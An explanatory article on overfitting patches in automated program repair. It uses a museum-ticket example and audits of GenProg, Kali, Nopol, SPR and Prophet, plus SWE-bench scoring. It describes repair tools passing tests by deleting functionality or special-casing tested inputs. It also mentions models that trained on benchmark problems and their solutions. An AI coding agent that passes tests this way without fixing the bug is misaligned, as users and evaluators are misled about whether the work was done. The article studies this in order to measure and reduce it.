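# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, from GenProg to language-model agents

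## What is an overfitting patch?

Automated program repair tools fix bugs without a human programmer writing the fix. A tool takes a faulty program and a description of what the program should do, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the source code. In most research, the description is a test suite, a collection of short checks that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program can receive, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Researchers call such a patch an overfitting patch, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

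The problem is older than language models. It affected GenProg, one of the earliest repair tools, and it affects the coding agents that now work on bug reports in large software projects. Repair tools have become much stronger since GenProg, but whether a smaller share of passing patches is now wrong depends on definitions that vary between papers.

### The repair loop

Repair starts from a program that fails at least one test in its test suite. In the standard set-up, which *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes, the failing test represents the bug and the passing tests represent behaviour that the tool must preserve. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides the repair process from there into three phases.

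The tool first has to find where to edit, a step known as fault localisation. A common method is to run the tests and record which lines each one executes. Lines that the failing test executes and the passing tests do not are the most suspicious. The tool then generates candidate patches at the suspicious places. It may delete a statement, copy one from elsewhere in the program, fill in a template or ask a language model for new code. In the final step, validation, the tool runs the test suite on each candidate and accepts those that pass every test. Some tools stop at the first candidate that passes, while others return several.

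Yu and colleagues distinguish this approach, called generate-and-validate repair, from synthesis-based repair, in which the tool turns the test results into a logical constraint and a solver constructs code that satisfies it. A synthesised patch passes the tests by design, so the tool discards fewer candidates, but the tests are still the only description of the bug.

Agents built on language models follow the same loop less strictly. An agent reads files, edits them, runs tests, reads the output and edits again, and it often writes new tests too. Test results therefore shape the patch at every step, and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that an evaluation should record which tests influenced the patch.

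### One bug, three patches

Take an invented function for a museum that charges 10 for a ticket, or 5 for a child under 12.

```python
def price(age):
    if age < 18:      # the bug: the limit should be 12
        return 5
    return 10
```

The suite has three tests, which require a price of 10 at ages 30, 70 and 15. The first two pass, but the third fails because the function returns 5 for a fifteen-year-old. Fault localisation points at `return 5`, the only line that the failing test executes and the other two do not.

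Here are three candidates that a tool might generate.

```python
# Correct fix
def price(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10

# Deletion of the failing branch
def price(age):
    return 10

# Special case for the tested input
def price(age):
    if age == 15:
        return 10
    if age < 18:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The table adds two tests that the museum's suite lacks, at ages 8 and 13.

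| Version | Age 30 → 10 | Age 70 → 10 | Age 15 → 10 | Not in the suite: age 8 → 5 | Not in the suite: age 13 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Correct fix | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Deletion | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Special case | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

All three patches pass the whole suite, so a tool that relies only on the suite has no reason to prefer the first. Deleting the branch doesn't break either passing test because neither test enters it. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools and found that the overwhelming majority of the accepted ones were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deletes functionality.

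### Plausible and correct

A plausible patch, or passing patch, is one that passes every test used to accept it. A correct patch gives the program its intended behaviour, including behaviour that no test checks. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. All three museum patches are plausible, and two overfit. A candidate that fails any of the tests is not plausible, so it does not count as overfitting.

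It is hard to establish what behavior is intended, because few projects write down everything their code should do. Researchers therefore usually rely on the reference patch, the fix that the project's own developers made (also called the gold, oracle or ground-truth patch). Zhang and colleagues define a correct patch as a plausible one that is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix. This definition is workable but, read strictly, a little too narrow. Suppose the museum's developers wrote `age < 12`. A patch with `age <= 11` is written differently but behaves the same for whole-number ages. A patch that raises an error for a negative age behaves differently from the reference, but it would be odd to call it wrong for that reason, since the museum has no rule about negative ages. Differences in wording, at least, are common. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177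 patches judged correct differed in syntax from the developers' own.

Every verdict depends on a test oracle, which is whatever decides the expected output. In the museum's suite, the oracle is the number 10 in each test. An oracle can also be a written specification, the reference patch or a person. It can be wrong, too loose or too strict. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong patch, and a false rejection occurs when it fails a correct one. An overfitting patch is a false acceptance by the tests it passes.

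### Partial fixes and broken behaviour

The two bad museum patches fail in different ways, and Yu and colleagues have precise terms for the difference. They split a program's possible inputs into those it handles wrongly, *I*<sub>bug</sub>, and those it handles correctly, *I*<sub>correct</sub>. For the museum, *I*<sub>bug</sub> is the ages 12 to 17. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on all of *I*<sub>bug</sub> without breaking it on any of *I*<sub>correct</sub>.

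A patch that repairs only part of *I*<sub>bug</sub> has the fault called incomplete fixing. The special case is an extreme instance, since it repairs one age out of six. A patch that breaks any input in *I*<sub>correct</sub> has the fault called regression introduction. Deletion has this fault because, although it corrects the price for every teenager, it takes the discount away from children under 12, who had been paying the right amount. One patch can have both faults. Changing the condition to `age == 14` would pass the three tests but leave fourteen-year-olds undercharged and overcharge the younger children.

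The special case never overcharges a visitor, but the deletion overcharges children whom the bug did not affect. A count of overfitting patches does not reflect this difference.

The difference also determines which remedies can work. A program can generate extra tests by running the existing code on new inputs and recording the outputs as the expected results. At age 8 this gives 5, which is right, and the new test would catch the deletion. At age 13 the faulty program also gives 5, so the new test would pass only if the bug remained. Extra tests therefore help only where the expected results come from a reliable source. Yu and colleagues tried generated tests on 224 real Java bugs with Nopol, a synthesis-based tool, discarding a generated test when Nopol could no longer find a patch that satisfied it. The extra tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs. For incomplete fixes, two cases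 improved and two got worse, according to Wu and colleagues' account of the same experiment.

### Visible and held-out tests

Visible tests are tests whose content or results the tool can use while it builds or selects a patch. Held-out tests are tests that the experimenter keeps from the tool and runs only on its final patch. In the museum example, the tests at ages 8 and 13 could be held-out tests, and each would expose one bad patch but miss the other. Passing a held-out test is better evidence that a patch is correct than passing a visible one, but held-out tests still check only a sample of the program's behavior.

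A test is no longer held out once a repair tool uses its result to revise a patch, even if the tool never sees the test's text and learns only that the patch failed. Wu and colleagues likewise allow such a test to stay in the final record but no longer count it as unseen validation.

A differential test is one on which a candidate patch and the reference patch behave differently. The test at age 8 is a differential test for the deletion patch. When the patches disagree, someone still has to decide whether the candidate is at fault, as the negative ages illustrate.

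### Defects4J and SWE-bench

Defects4J, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout the literature, is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with a faulty version of the program, a fixed version with the developers' change but no unrelated edits, and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) introduced the benchmark with 357 bugs from five programs, and version 3.0.1 holds 854 from 17 projects.

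*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets a larger task. It uses 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A model receives the issue text and the complete codebase, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The edited code must pass two sets of tests: fail-to-pass tests, which the reference patch turns from failing to passing, and pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and must keep passing. The typical task has about 51 tests of existing behaviour. There is less evidence that the issue itself is resolved, since only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test.

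SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI introduced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Before its release, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people labelling each one. They rated whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They could report tests that accept wrong solutions only in a free-text field, so a task's inclusion in the subset is little evidence that its tests catch overfitting patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the subset, citing faulty tests and models that had trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

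"Overfitting" describes different failures on different benchmarks. A classical tool repairing a Defects4J bug normally has the failing test and may fit its patch to that test. On SWE-bench, the experimenter withholds the fail-to-pass tests, so a wrong patch that passes them has usually not been fitted to them, and passes because they are too weak to expose the error. Both patches meet the definition of an overfitting patch because they are wrong but pass the tests used to evaluate them.

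### Two measures

The overfitting share is the number of overfitting patches divided by the number of plausible patches. Score inflation is the number of tasks counted as solved by an overfitting patch, divided by all tasks, in percentage points. When a tool submits one final patch per task, a single equation connects them:

score inflation = pass rate × overfitting share

Suppose a tool attempts 100 tasks and produces passing patches for 60, of which 12 are wrong. The overfitting share is 12/60, or 20%. The reported score is 60%, but the tool solved only 48% of the tasks. The score inflation is 12 percentage points, which equals the reported score times the overfitting share (60% × 20%).

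The share matters most to a developer who has a passing patch and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, while inflation matters to someone reading a leaderboard. Inflation can also put tools in the wrong order. A rival with 56 passing patches, 5 of them wrong, has solved 51 tasks and is the better tool despite its lower score. Neither measure accounts for false rejections, which lower a score. Some older tools return several passing patches for one bug, and a share counted over patches then doesn't convert directly into a number of tasks.

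As tools improve, the two measures can move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, for 100 tasks each.

| Tool | Passing patches | Wrong among them | Overfitting share | Score inflation | Really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9 points | 1 |
| Middling | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12 points | 48 |
| Strong | 80 | 14 | 17.5% | 14 points | 66 |
| Strong and more careful | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 10 points | 70 |

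The share falls from 90% for the weak tool to 17.5% for the strong one, while inflation rises from 9 points to 14. Inflation falls only if the share shrinks by a larger factor than the pass rate grows. For example, going from 60 passing patches to 80 multiplies the pass rate by 4/3, so a share of 20% would have to drop below 15% for inflation to fall.

Actual scores have covered most of that range. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues first tested on SWE-bench, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, so even if every passing patch had been wrong, its score would have been inflated by only 1.96 points. According to OpenAI, the best score on the Verified subset had reached 80.9% by February 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the task sets differ, but if 5% of the passing patches overfit, a score of 80.9% is inflated by about four points.

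## How did the first repair tools pass tests without fixing the bug?

Most of the first repair tools' passing patches removed the code that the failing test exercised, and no other test in the suite needed that code. The best-known case is GenProg, whose developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Three years later, Qi and colleagues reran the archived patches and found correct ones for two defects. For 37 of the other 53, no patch gave the right output even on the suite's own inputs, but faulty test scripts had accepted the patches. For the remaining 16, at least one patch gave the right output on those inputs, but none was correct.

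### How GenProg searches

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method that imitates natural selection. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe the tool in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). It starts with a population of random patches, scores each one by the tests it passes, and selects high-scoring patches as parents. It then combines the edits from two parents to create children, including each edit in a child with probability one half, and makes one more random edit to every parent and child. The cycle repeats until a patch passes the whole test suite or time runs out.

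Each GenProg edit deletes one whole statement, inserts a copy of another statement before it, or replaces it with such a copy. GenProg copies statements only from the program it is repairing and never writes new code, on the theory that a program that handles something incorrectly in one place often handles it correctly in another.

GenProg uses the tests to choose where to edit and to score candidate patches. It gives a statement a weight of 1 if only failing tests execute it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests do, and 0 if no test reaches it. To score a candidate, it runs all the failing tests and a random sample of the passing ones, and counts each failing test that now passes twice as heavily as the others. It then runs only the top-scoring candidates on the full suite.

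GenProg works on C programs, but the museum function shows what these edits can and cannot do. GenProg could reproduce the effect of the deletion patch by removing `return 5` or replacing it with a copy of `return 10`. It could not make the correct fix, which changes 18 to 12 inside the condition, because it copies only whole statements and no statement in the program contains `age < 12`.

For the 2012 evaluation, Le Goues and colleagues searched the version histories of eight open-source C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, for revisions that made a failing test pass. They found 105 defects in programs totalling 5.1 million lines, with 10,193 tests. They counted a defect as repaired if GenProg's patch passed the test suite. GenProg repaired 55 defects by this measure, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time. Qi and colleagues later found that 36 of the 105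 revisions deliberately changed what the program does rather than fixing a bug.

### The 2015 audit

The audit covered GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair tries random patches instead of evolving them. AE searches in a fixed order and tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested. Qi and colleagues applied each archived patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test suite's inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs. They then judged whether each passing patch had removed the defect.

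| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

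RSRepair's 24 defects were a subset of the 55 that GenProg had supposedly repaired, so its perfect score came from a favourable sample. The audit also examined at most five RSRepair patches per defect.

The largest drop in the table, from 55 defects to 18, comes from the scripts that ran the tests, not from gaps in the test suites. The library libtiff, which reads and writes image files, had 78 test scripts, and 73 of them checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. A patched program could write the wrong image and still pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches reported for GenProg, 137 produced wrong output on the suite's own inputs. Qi and colleagues understood that the scripts had been written by libtiff's developers rather than by GenProg's.

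In the PHP set-up, the script that ran each test was itself written in PHP, and the harness executed it with the patched interpreter. A patch that broke the interpreter could therefore also break the script meant to catch it. The harness read only the part of the return value that holds the exit code, which can be zero when a process crashes, so some crashes counted as passes. Le Goues and colleagues had reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but only 5 of those defects had a patch that passed every test.

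Whether such patches count as overfitting depends on the definition. A libtiff patch that writes a wrong image still passed the check GenProg used to accept it. Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible only if the program's output is right for every input in the suite. This separates patches accepted because of broken test scripts from those accepted because the suite lacked tests. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 were wrong, an overfitting share of 95%, compared with 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE. Counting every patch GenProg accepted would raise its share to 409 of 414, or 99%.

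These verdicts are unusually well supported for a manual audit. For each wrong patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the error, and the developers' version of the program passed every new test they had to write. They concede that correctness can be hard to judge in general, but say the intended behaviour was clear for all of these defects.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches in an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, with the same random seed. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. When they added tests against those too and ran it again, it found no patches.

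GenProg may have missed correct patches because its search space rarely contained them. The later tool SPR could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were within GenProg's search space. The test score GenProg uses to guide its search may also provide too little information. Most of the defects have a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passes every test but one, and the search cannot reward partial progress. Genetic search then has little advantage over random search, which is consistent with the report that RSRepair found patches faster than GenProg did.

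### Deletion as a repair strategy

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion or an early exit from a function, even though its patches could contain several insertions and replacements. According to Qi and colleagues, this typically happened when a feature had a bug and the suite's only test of that feature exposed it. Removing all or part of the feature made that test pass and affected no other test.

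Some generated patches passed the tests by removing security checks. In libtiff, a developer had coded an integer overflow check incorrectly. The check fired in one test when it should not have, and no test required it to fire, so the generated patches could pass by removing it. This brought back a known vulnerability (CVE-2006-2025) from an earlier version that lacked such a check, which let remote attackers run their own code. Patches for other programs removed a guard against a buffer overflow or broke ordinary uses of gzip and PHP.

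Some of the wrong patches did less damage. For two defects involving memory management errors, the generated patches removed the code that frees the memory. This usually introduces a leak, but the program may run for a long time before the leak matters, and human developers sometimes use the same workaround. A patch for the web server lighttpd removed the check that stopped the server from starting when its configuration file contained an unknown setting.

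To find out how much of the earlier tools' success came from deletion, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that can do nothing else. It makes three kinds of change:

- It fixes an `if` condition to true or false, so that one branch always runs.
- It inserts a `return` before a statement, so that the rest of the function never runs.
- It removes a statement, along with anything nested inside it.

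Kali applies these changes to the 500 most suspicious statements, in a fixed order, and keeps whatever passes the test suite. For each defect it patched, it had at most about 1,700 candidates to try, and it usually found the patch within tens of minutes. It produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 GenProg defects and correct patches for 3. Kali matched AE and beat GenProg, which produced plausible patches for 18 defects and correct patches for 2, even though GenProg's set-up required a person to name the source file to edit and Kali's did not.

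The comparison undermines the benchmark at least as much as the tools. If a program that only deletes code can patch as many defects as a repair system, the number of defects patched is not evidence that the system can repair anything. The comparison doesn't show whether copying statements could help on other bugs, but a later experiment on Java programs found that copying sometimes did.

Even Kali's wrong patches were often close to the right place. Kali had only wrong patches for 24 defects. By Qi and colleagues' classification, 13 of these defects had a patch that changed the same line as the developers' fix, and 5 more had one in the same function. They suggest using such patches as a debugging aid, to show a developer where the fault lies and what it affects.

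### The same tools on Java bugs

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015) rebuilt GenProg and Kali for Java as jGenProg and jKali. They ran these and their own tool, Nopol, on 224 bugs from four of the projects in Defects4J. Unlike GenProg's developers, who had tested it on a benchmark they assembled themselves, they had no part in choosing the bugs. Together, the three tools found plausible patches for 47 of them.

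One of these bugs, number 8 from the Commons Math library, makes a good specimen. The method draws a number of random values and returns them in an array. In simplified form:

```java
T[] sample(int sampleSize) {
    T[] out = newArray(typeOfFirstValue, sampleSize);  // the bug
    for (int i = 0; i < sampleSize; i++) {
        out[i] = sample();               // jKali deletes this line
    }
    return out;
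}
```

The method gives the array the type of the first value in the distribution. If that value is an integer and a later draw produces a decimal number, the array can't hold it and the program throws an exception. The developers fixed this by giving the array a more general type. jKali deleted the assignment in the loop, so the method stores nothing and never throws the exception. The patched method returns an array of the right length with nothing in it.

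The patch passes because the failing test draws one sample and checks only that the array has length 1, not what it contains. jGenProg got the same result with a different edit, replacing the assignment with a statement that has no effect.

An early version of the study covered 42 plausible patches, and Qi and colleagues reported that 8 of them were undoubtedly correct. The fuller version covers all 84 patches the three tools produced. One analyst examined each patch and called it correct if it was identical or equivalent to the reference patch.

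| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 67–81% |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 82–95% |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 71–86% |
| All three | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 | 73–87% |

The lower end of each range counts every undecided patch as correct, and the upper end counts them all as incorrect. The analysts left a patch undecided when none of them knew the program's subject well enough to judge it. The 11 correct patches fix 9 different bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), a later version of the study, also reports 9 correctly fixed bugs.

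The Java results were more favorable to copying existing code than the C results. jGenProg correctly repaired four bugs for which jKali had no correct patch. In one of them, a method call was missing an argument, and jGenProg replaced it with a complete call from elsewhere in the same class, exactly as the developers did. GenProg's designers had this kind of case in mind, where the program already contains the fix, but it was uncommon, and jGenProg correctly repaired only 5 of 224 bugs.

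### When deletion is the right fix

Deleting code is the correct fix when the code should not have been there. This was true of the PHP defect that all four C tools repaired. It involved `substr_compare`, a function that compares parts of two strings, and the developers fixed it by removing an `if` statement. Kali made the statement's condition always false. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) uses this patch as its example of a removal equivalent to the human fix. In Java, jKali's one correct patch also repaired a defect where removing a statement was the right fix.

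Removing code is rarely the correct fix. Kali correctly fixed 3 of the 27 defects it patched, and jKali correctly fixed 1 of 22. Ginelli and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 failed builds from 674 Java projects and concluded that removal patches are often not enough to fix the bug.

They also describe a case where a removal patch is wrong but useful. A developer changes a feature and forgets to update its tests, which then fail. A tool can make them pass by removing the new code, which restores the old behaviour. The developer should reject this patch and correct the tests, because the program was right and the tests were out of date. A tool that defines correct behaviour by the test suite cannot detect that the tests are out of date.

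While choosing a tool for their study, Ginelli and colleagues found another evaluation failure like the one at PHP. An earlier experiment had credited Arja-Kali, a separate Java version of Kali, with 72 Defects4J patches. When they applied the patches, only 23 worked. Another 46 made the failing test pass but broke other tests. Judging by the log files, the tool had checked its patches against only part of the suite. A count of passing patches is reliable only if there is evidence that all the tests were run, and five years after the audit that evidence was still sometimes missing.

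### Conditions that fit only the tested inputs

Nopol repairs only conditions. It either rewrites the condition of an `if` or puts a new condition in front of a statement so that the statement runs only when the condition is true. It turns the tests into examples of which variable values should make the condition true or false, then passes these examples to a solver, as synthesis-based tools do. SemFix, an earlier tool for C, used a solver in a similar way to find expressions that give the right output on every test.

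The solver guarantees that its expression agrees with all the examples, but usually many expressions do. In the museum function, the tests at ages 30, 70 and 15 all need the condition for the child price to be false:

| Candidate condition | Age 30: false | Age 70: false | Age 15: false | Age 8: true (extra test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age < 12` (correct) | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| `false` | fits | fits | fits | does not fit |
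| `age < 9` | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| `age == 8` | fits | fits | fits | fits |

With the original three tests, the solver may return the constant `false`, which removes the child price just as deletion does. A fourth test at age 8 rules that out but still permits `age == 8`, which gives the child price only at the tested age. Only tests close to the boundary, at ages 11 and 12, would force the solver towards the right limit.

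Martinez and colleagues found both kinds of error in real patches. When the test suite specified little of the faulty code's behaviour, Nopol could add a condition that kept the code from running, which had the same effect as deleting it. When the suite specified more of the behaviour, the wrong patches tended to fit only the test data. For example, one bug's failing test uses a 2 × 2 matrix, so a tool may produce a patch that works only for matrices of that size.

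One of Nopol's patches was correct partly by luck. In a stopwatch class, stopping a suspended timer overwrote the stop time already saved. The developers added a check that the timer was still running. Nopol's condition instead compared the saved stop time with a constant equal to 1. The two checks are equivalent because the class stores −1 as the stop time while the timer runs and a time in milliseconds once someone suspends it. Nopol's patch depends on this convention, which is unrelated to the constant, and Martinez and colleagues found the developers' version easier to understand.

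Nopol patched 35 bugs and jGenProg patched 27, but each tool had 5 correct patches, and the ranges for their overfitting shares overlap. Because these counts are small and the tools succeeded on different bugs, the results don't establish which method is better, but they do show that overfitting was not limited to random search.

### Held-out tests on student programs

The audits of C and Java patches depended on people reading code. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, instead used a second test suite, which let them judge many thousands of patches in the same way. They needed programs small enough to test thoroughly and took them from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, where students had submitted 998 faulty versions of six short assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions were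 13 to 24 lines long.

Every assignment had two suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the repair tools could use it. Smith and colleagues held out the other, which they produced mainly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates inputs to exercise its branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution so that the expected outputs would be right. Researchers repeated this design with language models in 2025.

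Smith and colleagues ran GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) on 778 of the programs. They gave the tools either the full test suite or a random 25%, 50% or 75% of it, with 20 attempts at each setting. GenProg found at least one passing patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%.

For both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests; the means were 69% and 72%, respectively. These medians imply that at least half of each tool's patches overfit, though they don't give the exact share, because every patch at or below the median failed at least a quarter of the held-out tests. AE, which Smith and colleagues tested less extensively, did worse, with a median of 50%.

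Better test coverage helped both tools. Patches built with a larger part of the instructor's suite passed more of the held-out tests (p < 0.001), though Smith and colleagues caution that none of the effects they measured this way was large. The origin of the tests made a bigger difference. When they swapped the suites, so that the tools worked from the KLEE tests and the patches were evaluated on the instructor's tests, the patches were much worse, even though the KLEE tests covered every branch of the instructor's solution.

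For example, one student's median function returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Given the KLEE tests, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number in almost every case where the first is larger than the second, even when the third is not the median.

| Input | Median | Original program | GenProg's patch | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
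| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | no result | 1 | KLEE (visible) |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no result | 6 | instructor's (held out) |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | instructor's (held out) |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | instructor's (held out) |

The KLEE suite has only one input in which the first number is larger than the second, and in that input the third number is the median. The patch fits this one example and passes all six KLEE tests. Of the instructor's seven tests, it fixes the one that the unpatched program failed but breaks two that used to pass.

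Such damage was common enough to change the average result. The better the original program was, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to break held-out tests rather than fix them, and its patched programs were often worse than the originals. GenProg's average effect was negative for programs that passed fewer than 75% of the visible tests and only slightly positive above that. The TrpAutoRepair result is a problem for practical use, since software in use normally passes most of its tests.

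Two simple remedies for overfitting failed. GenProg trims its patches to remove unnecessary edits, and earlier work had claimed that this reduced overfitting, but trimmed and untrimmed patches passed held-out tests at the same rate. Smith and colleagues also combined at least three GenProg patches for the same program by voting on each output. This did no better than a single patch, probably because the patches were too similar.

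The students had faced a similar task. When they submitted a program, the grading system told them how many of the instructor's tests it passed but did not show them the tests. Their final versions overfitted too. In an earlier technical report on 956 of the bugs, Smith and colleagues had concluded that the students overfitted more than the tools did when both worked from the instructor's tests. In the published paper, which covered 998 bugs, they found no significant difference. The students were beginners and the programs were tiny, so we can infer little about professional developers from this result. It does suggest that overfitting comes from working towards a score on a limited set of tests, whether a person or a tool does the work.

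### How GenProg's developers responded

GenProg's developers took part in some of this criticism. Le Goues, the lead author of the 2012 evaluation, also co-wrote the student-program study, which found that GenProg's patches overfit. Qi and colleagues thank Westley Weimer, another GenProg creator, for commenting on a draft of the audit. They report that the benchmark's maintainers knew of the faulty scripts and were working on them. By the time the audit went to its publisher, a crash in the PHP script no longer counted as a pass. However, the harness still ran the tests with the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

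GenProg's project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still states that the tool repaired 55 of 105 bugs and does not mention the audit's findings. Researchers have given the audit more attention, and in 2025 the software-testing conference ISSTA scheduled a "most influential paper" talk on it by Qi and colleagues.

The audit was possible only because the developers of GenProg and the other two tools had published their patches, and GenProg's test infrastructure was also public. Qi and colleagues wanted to include PAR, another prominent repair tool of the period, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests to its developers.

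## Why can wrong patches outnumber correct ones among those that pass?

A repair tool may try thousands of candidate patches, nearly all of them wrong. If even a small fraction of the wrong ones pass the tests, they can outnumber the few correct ones. GenProg was poorly suited to studying this effect because its search space contained hardly any correct patches. SPR and Prophet, two later tools for C programs, could generate correct patches for many more defects, but hundreds of wrong patches passed the same tests.

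### The search spaces of SPR and Prophet

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the correct and the plausible patches that these two tools, which they had built, could generate. They excluded 36 of the 105 defects in GenProg's benchmark because they were deliberate changes, leaving 69.

SPR and Prophet generate the same candidate patches and differ only in the order they test them. Both edit the 200 most suspicious statements in a few set ways. They can add a clause to an `if` condition, make a statement conditional, insert an early exit from a loop or function, initialise a variable, or replace a variable, constant or function call with another. They can also copy a statement and change a value in the copy.

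A new condition compares a variable with a constant, which must be a value the variable took in a failing test. The failing test for the museum function uses age 15, so this rule allows `age < 18 and age != 15`, which has the same effect as the special-case patch.

Long and Rinard tested 16 settings for the size of the search space. They let the tools edit the first 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, and they switched two extensions on or off. One extension lets new conditions use `<` and `>` and compare two variables. The other allows a simple expression, such as the sum of two variables, in place of a single value.

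For 45 of the 69 defects, no setting included a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24, for up to 12 hours per defect and setting, and recorded every patch that passed. No search space contained more than four correct patches for any defect. The table gives the totals for the standard setting, with 200 statements and no extensions.

| Defects | Tool | Plausible patches found | Correct among them | Overfitting share |
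|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP (13) | SPR | 197 | 15 | 92% |
| PHP (13) | Prophet | 285 | 18 | 94% |
| Other programs (11) | SPR | 2,558 | 8 | 99.7% |
| Other programs (11) | Prophet | 2,564 | 7 | 99.7% |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference between PHP and the rest to its test suite. PHP has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark. For three PHP defects, every wrong candidate that the tools tried failed the suite. Still, most of PHP's passing patches were wrong. The table also leaves out the 45 defects with no correct patch in any of the search spaces, where every passing patch would have been wrong.

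### Testing the likeliest patches first

These shares count every patch that passed within 12 hours. A developer who looks only at the first passing patch is much more likely to get a correct one, because neither tool tests its candidates in random order.

SPR tests candidate patches in an order that its developers wrote by hand. It begins with patches that change only a condition, then tries those that insert or guard statements. Prophet orders candidates with a statistical model that Long and Rinard fitted to correct patches by human developers. The model scores each candidate on features such as the kind of edit, the surrounding code, and how the program uses the same values elsewhere. The fitting procedure chooses the feature weights that make the human patches most probable. Prophet tests candidates in order of their estimated probability of being correct.

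In the standard setting, the search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects. Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them, and SPR's was correct for 11. GenProg had correct patches for only one of the 69 defects.

Long and Rinard also compared the rankings with random order. They imagined a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per defect and stops at the first correct one. For the programs other than PHP, this developer would find correct patches for 5 defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, but for only about 2 defects after reading 76 in random order. For PHP, the developer would find correct patches for 11 defects in Prophet's order and about 10 in random order. The ranking mattered more where more wrong patches had passed the tests.

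### Why larger search spaces lost correct repairs

The largest setting, with 2,000 statements and both extensions, contained correct patches for all 24 defects, five more than the standard setting. Yet both tools produced fewer correct repairs with it. The table combines the results for PHP and the other programs.

| Number of defects | SPR, standard | SPR, largest | Prophet, standard | Prophet, largest |
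|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch in the search space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First passing patch correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong patch passed first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The last three rows cover only defects with a correct patch in the search space, so they add up to the first.

Some of the losses occurred because the average search space grew more than twelvefold and the tools often ran out of time before any candidate passed. Weak tests make this worse, because a tool can drop a candidate as soon as it fails one test but must run the whole suite on a wrong candidate that passes.

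The other cause is that wrong patches block correct ones by passing first. This happened without any timeouts when Long and Rinard turned on Prophet's condition extension for the PHP defects and left the limit at 200 statements. The number of defects for which the first passing patch was correct fell from 10 to 7, and in each of the three lost cases a wrong patch had passed first.

The museum function suggests how this happens. The extension allows `age < 18 and age < 15` and `age < 18 and age > 15`, which both pass the suite's three tests but are wrong. It still does not allow the correct limit of 12, because 15 is the only age in the failing test.

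A longer time limit would reduce the timeouts but not the blocking. A developer who reviewed every passing patch would not recover all the losses either. Prophet found a correct patch somewhere among those that passed within 12 hours for 18 defects in the standard setting and 10 in the largest.

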